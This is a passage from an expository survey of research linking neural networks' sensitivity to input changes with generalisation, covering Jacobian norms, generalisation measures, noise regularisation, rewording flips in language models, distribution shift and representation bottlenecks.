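In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied networks in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Their four data sets contained handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs in either 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. They compared this measure, which requires no labels, with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy.

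Sensitivity varied greatly across the input space. The researchers moved the input of a trained 20-layer network along a closed path through three training digits. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between, more so when the three digits belonged to different classes. Along random paths far from any digit, the norm stayed uniform. This agrees with the finding by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues that training magnifies differences near class boundaries.

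For the main comparison, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with random settings, from 1 to 65,536 units per layer and from 2 to 65 layers. They kept only those that had learned their training images almost perfectly, which left about 2,000 for each set of colour photographs. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap, and a smaller experiment showed the same relationship on all four data sets. The evidence consists of plots without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how much of the variation the norm explains. The norm was still a better guide to the gap than the number of parameters. The best network for CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

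Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. Networks that learned random labels were more sensitive and had a much larger generalisation gap than networks that learned the true ones. This makes sense because a network that gives unrelated labels to similar images has to change its output over short distances. Sensitivity and the gap both fell when the researchers added shifted and mirrored training images, replaced saturating units with ones that set negative values to zero, or trained on small random batches instead of the whole data set.

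For individual images, the norm is much less reliable. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Under simplifying assumptions, the Jacobian of p is proportional to p(1 − p), the same factor as in the example with two possible tokens. This factor is small whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Consistent with this, most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

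### Sensitivity and the variance of the test loss

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, suggested a reason for the correlation. If we train the same architecture many times from different random weights, the expected squared error on new examples has three parts. The *bias* comes from the average prediction being wrong, the *variance* comes from the networks disagreeing with one another, and the third part comes from errors in the labels. They argue that sensitivity estimates the variance.

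A single linear unit shows how this can work. Suppose its d weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s², and its inputs have an average square of σ_x². For a given input, the variance of the output across networks is then about s²dσ_x². Adding input noise with variance σ_ε² gives the output of any one network a variance of about s²dσ_ε². The two variances differ only by the factor σ_x²/σ_ε², so we can estimate how much many networks would disagree by adding noise to the input of one.

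For a deep classifier with K classes and small bias, further approximations give a test loss of

L ≈ √[ (K − 1)/(2K) · S · σ_x²/σ_ε² ],

where S is the variance of the average change in the class scores when noise is added. These are the scores before the *softmax*, the step that converts them into probabilities. The derivation treats trained weights as if they were still independent random numbers, which is a strong assumption, and Forouzesh and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude. Yet it fitted well for convolutional networks, including ResNets and VGGs, trained on part of CIFAR-10. On logarithmic scales, S and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Fully connected networks that predicted house prices showed a similar relationship, so it isn't confined to images.

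The high correlation partly reflects the scale of the scores. Doubling every score changes no classifications, but it quadruples S and roughly doubles the loss. S and the loss can therefore both be higher in one network than in another that is equally accurate. Some of the networks also started from unusually large random weights, which spread both quantities over a wide range. Across four standard architectures with accuracies up to 87%, the correlation was 0.648.

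In the same four architectures, the Jacobian norm after the softmax, which Novak and colleagues had used, had a correlation of only 0.116 with the test loss, compared with 0.414 for the norm before the softmax. Novak and colleagues had found the norm before the softmax less predictive, but they studied different architectures and compared sensitivity with accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with the loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

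Forouzesh and colleagues add that S cannot fully explain errors from randomly labelled data, and that the approximation is poor when training data are scarce, because the bias is no longer small. They do not claim that lower sensitivity causes the lower loss.

### Noise that dies out and smaller descriptions

A theoretical argument by Arora and colleagues, in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), connects robustness inside the network to errors on new examples. It starts from a counting rule. If a classifier has q adjustable numbers with r possible values each, there are r^q possible classifiers. With m independent training examples, we can be 95% confident that the test error exceeds the training error by at most

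√[(q ln r + ln 20)/(2m)],

whichever of these classifiers training selects. With 50,000 examples and 256 values per number, a million adjustable numbers give a bound of 7.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A thousand numbers give 0.24.

The bound would therefore be much tighter if a large network had nearly the same outputs as one with a short description. Arora and colleagues observed that noise injected at one layer of a trained network tends to die out in the later layers. Replacing a layer's weights with a simpler approximation also disturbs its output. If the later layers remove most of this disturbance, the simplified network still gives nearly the same outputs, and the counting rule applies to its shorter description.

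The guarantee applies to the simplified network, and the original may have a different error on new examples. The guarantee also requires noise to shrink, but small disturbances did not shrink in the language models that Jing and colleagues studied.

### Large comparisons of possible predictors

A measure that predicts generalisation in one set of networks can fail in another. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They stopped training when the training loss reached about 0.01, so that differences in fit to the training data would not explain the results.

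They scored each measure by the share of network pairs it ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one 0. The spectral bound, which relies on the product of the layers' largest stretch factors, scored −0.537, so it ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly. When only depth varied, it scored −0.908. Deeper networks generalised better in these experiments, but each additional layer adds another factor to the product. The same product gives the Lipschitz bounds that greatly overestimate how much a deep network stretches real inputs.

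Some measures did better, and the best sharpness measure scored 0.484, or about 74% of pairs ranked correctly. *Sharpness* is the sensitivity of the training loss to changes in the weights, here scaled to the size of each weight. The score gives some indirect support to the idea that robustness matters, because changing the first layer's weights by ΔW changes its total inputs by ΔW x, much as input noise would. But a network can respond very differently to weight changes and input noise, and these scores do not test the Jacobian norm itself.

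Jiang and colleagues also showed that an overall score can easily be misleading. A measure that used only a network's depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362, almost as high as the path norm, which is based on the weights along all paths through the network and scored 0.373. They therefore also computed scores among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged these over the seven settings. On this average, the depth measure scored only 0.11, while the path norm scored 0.311.

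A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can still fail consistently in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 related measures in 1.6 million ranking evaluations. Each measure had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Several were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings that used photographs of house numbers, but none was reliable across both that data set and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

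### Sensitivity to deformations relative to noise

The Jacobian norm treats all directions in input space alike, although some changes to an image matter more than others. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, separated two kinds of change. One was a *diffeomorphism*, here a random smooth deformation that moves pixels by about one pixel width. The other was random noise that changed the pixel values by the same overall amount. Their measure was

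R = (squared output change from deformation) / (squared output change from noise),

with both changes taken as typical values over many images. If R is 1, the network is equally sensitive to both.

R was close to 1 before training. During training, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks but rose in fully connected networks. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2√R, and the logarithms of R and the error had a correlation of 0.97. An R of 0.25 corresponds to an error of about 10%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%.

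Neither sensitivity to noise nor sensitivity to deformations predicted the error nearly as well alone as the two did together. In the modern networks, more training data always made the output more sensitive to noise, while sensitivity to deformations sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Petrini and colleagues concluded that better classifiers are more sensitive to small input changes, which seems to contradict the results of Novak and colleagues.

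They explain the higher sensitivity with a task in which the class depends on one coordinate and a second coordinate is irrelevant. Suppose two training points lie on either side of the class boundary, at −0.05 and 0.05 on the relevant coordinate, and are 3 apart on the irrelevant one. The network should output −1 for the first point and 1 for the second. A network that ignores the irrelevant coordinate has to change its output by 2 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 20, while one that uses both coordinates can spread the change over a distance of about 3, a slope of about 0.67. The first network is about 30 times as sensitive here, but its boundary is correct for every value of the irrelevant coordinate.

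The two studies may be compatible because they made different comparisons. Novak and colleagues compared fully connected networks trained on the same data. Such networks do not learn to treat deformations differently from noise, so a single number may describe their sensitivity well enough. Petrini and colleagues varied the architecture and the amount of data, so a network could become more sensitive to noise while learning which changes to ignore. However, their main result is only a correlation across 15 architectures on one data set, though they report similar results on other data sets.

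### Targets that need a sensitive network

Low sensitivity, or even a small generalisation gap, is informative only if the network also fits its training data. A constant function has zero sensitivity because it gives the same output for every input. With ten equally common classes, it is wrong 90% of the time on both the training and the test data, so its generalisation gap is also zero. For this reason, Novak and colleagues kept only networks with almost perfect training accuracy.

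Some tasks require high sensitivity. The *parity* of a list of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise, so changing any single entry changes the answer. *Relating Generalization in Deep Neural Networks to Sensitivity of Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) defines the *perturbation sensitivity* of a function on such lists as the probability that flipping one random entry of a random input changes the output. It is 0 for a constant function, about 0.5 for a random function and 1 for parity.

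This definition limits how well an insensitive network can do. Suppose a network is wrong on a share e of all inputs. Choose a random input and flip one random entry. If the network is right about both versions, its output changes exactly when the correct answer does. The chance that it is wrong about at least one of them is no more than 2e, so

e ≥ ½ |sensitivity of the target − sensitivity of the network|.

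If the task is parity, a network with a sensitivity of 0.5 must be wrong on at least 25% of inputs. Extra data or better training cannot bring the error below 25% unless the network becomes more sensitive.

Disselhoff and Wand tested how well networks learn targets of different sensitivity. They trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are grids of black and white cells updated in steps by a local rule, several steps ahead. The architecture could represent every rule exactly, so any failures came from the learning process. The experiments on predictions two and three steps ahead covered 2,880 rules. More sensitive rules needed far more training examples, and the number seemed to grow almost exponentially with sensitivity. Above a sensitivity of about 0.3, learning quickly became much harder.

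Networks thus seem to learn insensitive functions more easily, which helps when the correct answer is insensitive to small changes in the input. For example, most small changes to a photograph do not change what it shows. Novak and colleagues expect the same in many perceptual tasks but warn against assuming it elsewhere, such as in weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so an accurate forecast many days ahead has to amplify small differences in today's measurements.

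### Training a network to be less sensitive

If lower sensitivity caused better generalisation, reducing sensitivity during training should help. A simple way to do this is to add noise to the inputs. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Christopher Bishop showed that for squared loss and small noise, this has nearly the same effect as penalising the Jacobian.

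For a network with a single output f(x) and a target y, let η be normally distributed noise with a variance of σ² in each input. To second order,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη + ½ηᵀHη,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. We can subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single η average to zero, (Jη)² averages to σ²‖J‖_F², and ηᵀHη averages to σ² tr H, where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The average loss is therefore about

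(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖J‖_F² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H.

If the network is flexible enough and has enough data, f(x) ends up close to the average of y for each x. The errors f(x) − y then cancel on average, so the last term disappears to this order, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty of σ² times the squared Jacobian norm.

For a linear function, H is zero and the result is exact. Suppose y = 2x, x has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the network computes wx. With a noise variance of 0.25, training minimises (w − 2)² + 0.25w², so w is 1.6 instead of 2. The average squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.8 on inputs with this noise, but rises from 0 to 0.16 on clean inputs. The penalty therefore makes the network more robust to noise but less accurate on new clean examples. If there were few training examples and their labels contained errors, the same penalty could improve both robustness and accuracy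 by limiting how far those errors move w.

Training can also penalise the Jacobian directly. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) report in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that this made image classifiers more robust to random noise and adversarial perturbations without a severe loss of accuracy on clean images. The penalty helps much more with noisy versions of images than with new images. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity further, but usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

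A Lipschitz bound is stricter still, because it limits the stretch at every input and in every direction. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, and the one with a much lower bound was more robust to adversarial perturbations but no more accurate on clean images. Their small transformer with a bound below 2 still predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy, but a larger one with a bound below 10 was only about half as accurate on internet text as an ordinary model.

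This drawback may be partly unavoidable. Replacing "France" with "Spain" in a question about capital cities should change the answer, so a language model has to be very sensitive to some small changes. But the experiment cannot show how sensitive it has to be, because the calculated bound is far above the true stretch. Forcing the bound below 10 therefore keeps the true stretch far below 10.

### When rewording a problem changes the answer

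For a language model, the closest equivalent of grain in a photograph is a change in wording that keeps the meaning the same. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made such changes to 677 school mathematics problems, replacing the characters' names in about half and rewriting numbers in the rest, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They then counted *flips*, in which a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

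The flip rate was 45.1% for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewriting numbers caused about twice as many flips as changing names, up to 63.1% in Mistral. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, and part of it could come from how the experiment extracted final answers from the models' text. Flips count only right answers that became wrong, so calculating the fall in accuracy would require subtracting the wrong answers that rewording made right.

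To find where the original and reworded problems diverged, Han and colleagues applied the model's final readout to the state after each layer, a method called the *logit lens*, and compared the token probabilities for the two versions. In Mistral, the most likely token first differed at layer 9.1 on average when the rewording changed the answer, compared with layer 11.6 when it did not. In the other two models, it also differed about two layers earlier when the answer changed. By Mistral's last layer, the difference between the two sets of probabilities was 9.9 times as large for problems whose answer changed as for those whose answer stayed the same, up from 1.7 times at layer 4.

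This fits the idea that small differences grow across layers until they change the output, but the growth only weakly predicts which answers will flip. After the first divergence, the difference grew in 62% of Mistral's remaining layers for flipped problems and in 54% for stable ones. The share of layers with growth distinguished flipped from stable problems with a score of 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama and 0.560 in Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The final readout may also misrepresent early states, since the model normally applies it only after the last layer.

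A more direct test ran the reworded problem but replaced the states at the changed positions in one layer with those from the original. Out of 60 flipped problems per model, this restored the correct answer for 43 in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. The failure in Llama therefore often passes through a few identifiable states, while in the other two it seems to involve many layers or positions at once. Locating the failure helped only a little in repairing it. Adding a correction vector to Llama's states fixed 12.2% of its flips, compared with 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral.

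All three models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the flip rates may not apply to current systems. The analysis also focuses on the position of the final answer, but a model that writes out its reasoning may make its first mistake many words earlier. From then on, the two texts differ in content as well as wording.

### Photographs from a changed source

Noise added by a computer is a *synthetic shift*. In a *natural shift*, the images come from a different source, such as newly collected photographs or video frames. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions of both kinds.

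More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, so Taori and colleagues asked whether a classifier did better on them than its ordinary accuracy would predict. If classifiers with 75% accuracy on the original test typically reach 63% on new photographs, one that reaches 68% has 5 points of *effective robustness*. Methods that increased robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no effective robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases, though most of the accuracy loss remained.

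Later work strengthened the case for varied data. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, lost much less accuracy under natural shifts than earlier classifiers. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separately tested possible causes, including the captions, the training objective and the size of the data set. The variety of the training images explained most of the gain. A low Jacobian norm limits the effect of small changes to training images, but a photograph of a chair from an unusual angle may differ greatly from every training image.

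### Compact representations and unfamiliar systems

Another proposal is that a network can cope with a change in the source of its inputs if it learns a compact representation of that source. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a fixed random reservoir of 500 units. The inputs came from systems with three variables, such as the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The researchers randomly rotated each system into ten-dimensional space and added noise. The network had to predict the next input.

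Rajpal and Goodman placed a narrow trained layer, the *bottleneck*, between the reservoir and the linear readout. Without it, the network fitted its training data but failed when they rotated the same three systems differently or used three new systems. The network with the bottleneck succeeded at both, with errors about as low on new systems as on new rotations of the familiar ones. They conclude that the bottleneck is necessary for this kind of generalisation.

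The effect of the bottleneck's width makes this conclusion doubtful. Predictions improved as the bottleneck widened and were best at ten units, the dimension of the input, although each system has only three variables. The bottleneck is linear, so it and the readout together form a single linear map from 500 units to ten outputs. Any such map can pass through ten intermediate units without loss, so at its best width the bottleneck does not restrict what the network can compute. It still changes how the network learns, because gradient descent trains the bottleneck on many random rotations, while a separate linear fit determines the readout.

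The network may also have learned something simpler than the hidden systems, such as predicting the next input by adding the latest change to the current input. This rule is reasonably accurate for smooth trajectories, whatever the system and however it is rotated, so it would work equally well on familiar and new systems. It would need all ten dimensions, because a new rotation can place the three variables along any directions, but only about three dimensions would be active for any one system. Rajpal and Goodman did find that the bottleneck's activity had about as many dimensions as the underlying system.

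They also measured how well the three main components of the bottleneck's activity predicted their own future, compared with the sum of the predictions from single reservoir units. This difference fell and then rose during training, and networks whose components predicted their own future better made smaller errors. Recordings from eight rats learning a maze showed a similar fall and rise, but the experiment did not test the rats on anything new. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether generalisation requires a compact representation. Training a readout without a bottleneck by the same gradient descent on the same rotations would help separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of its training.
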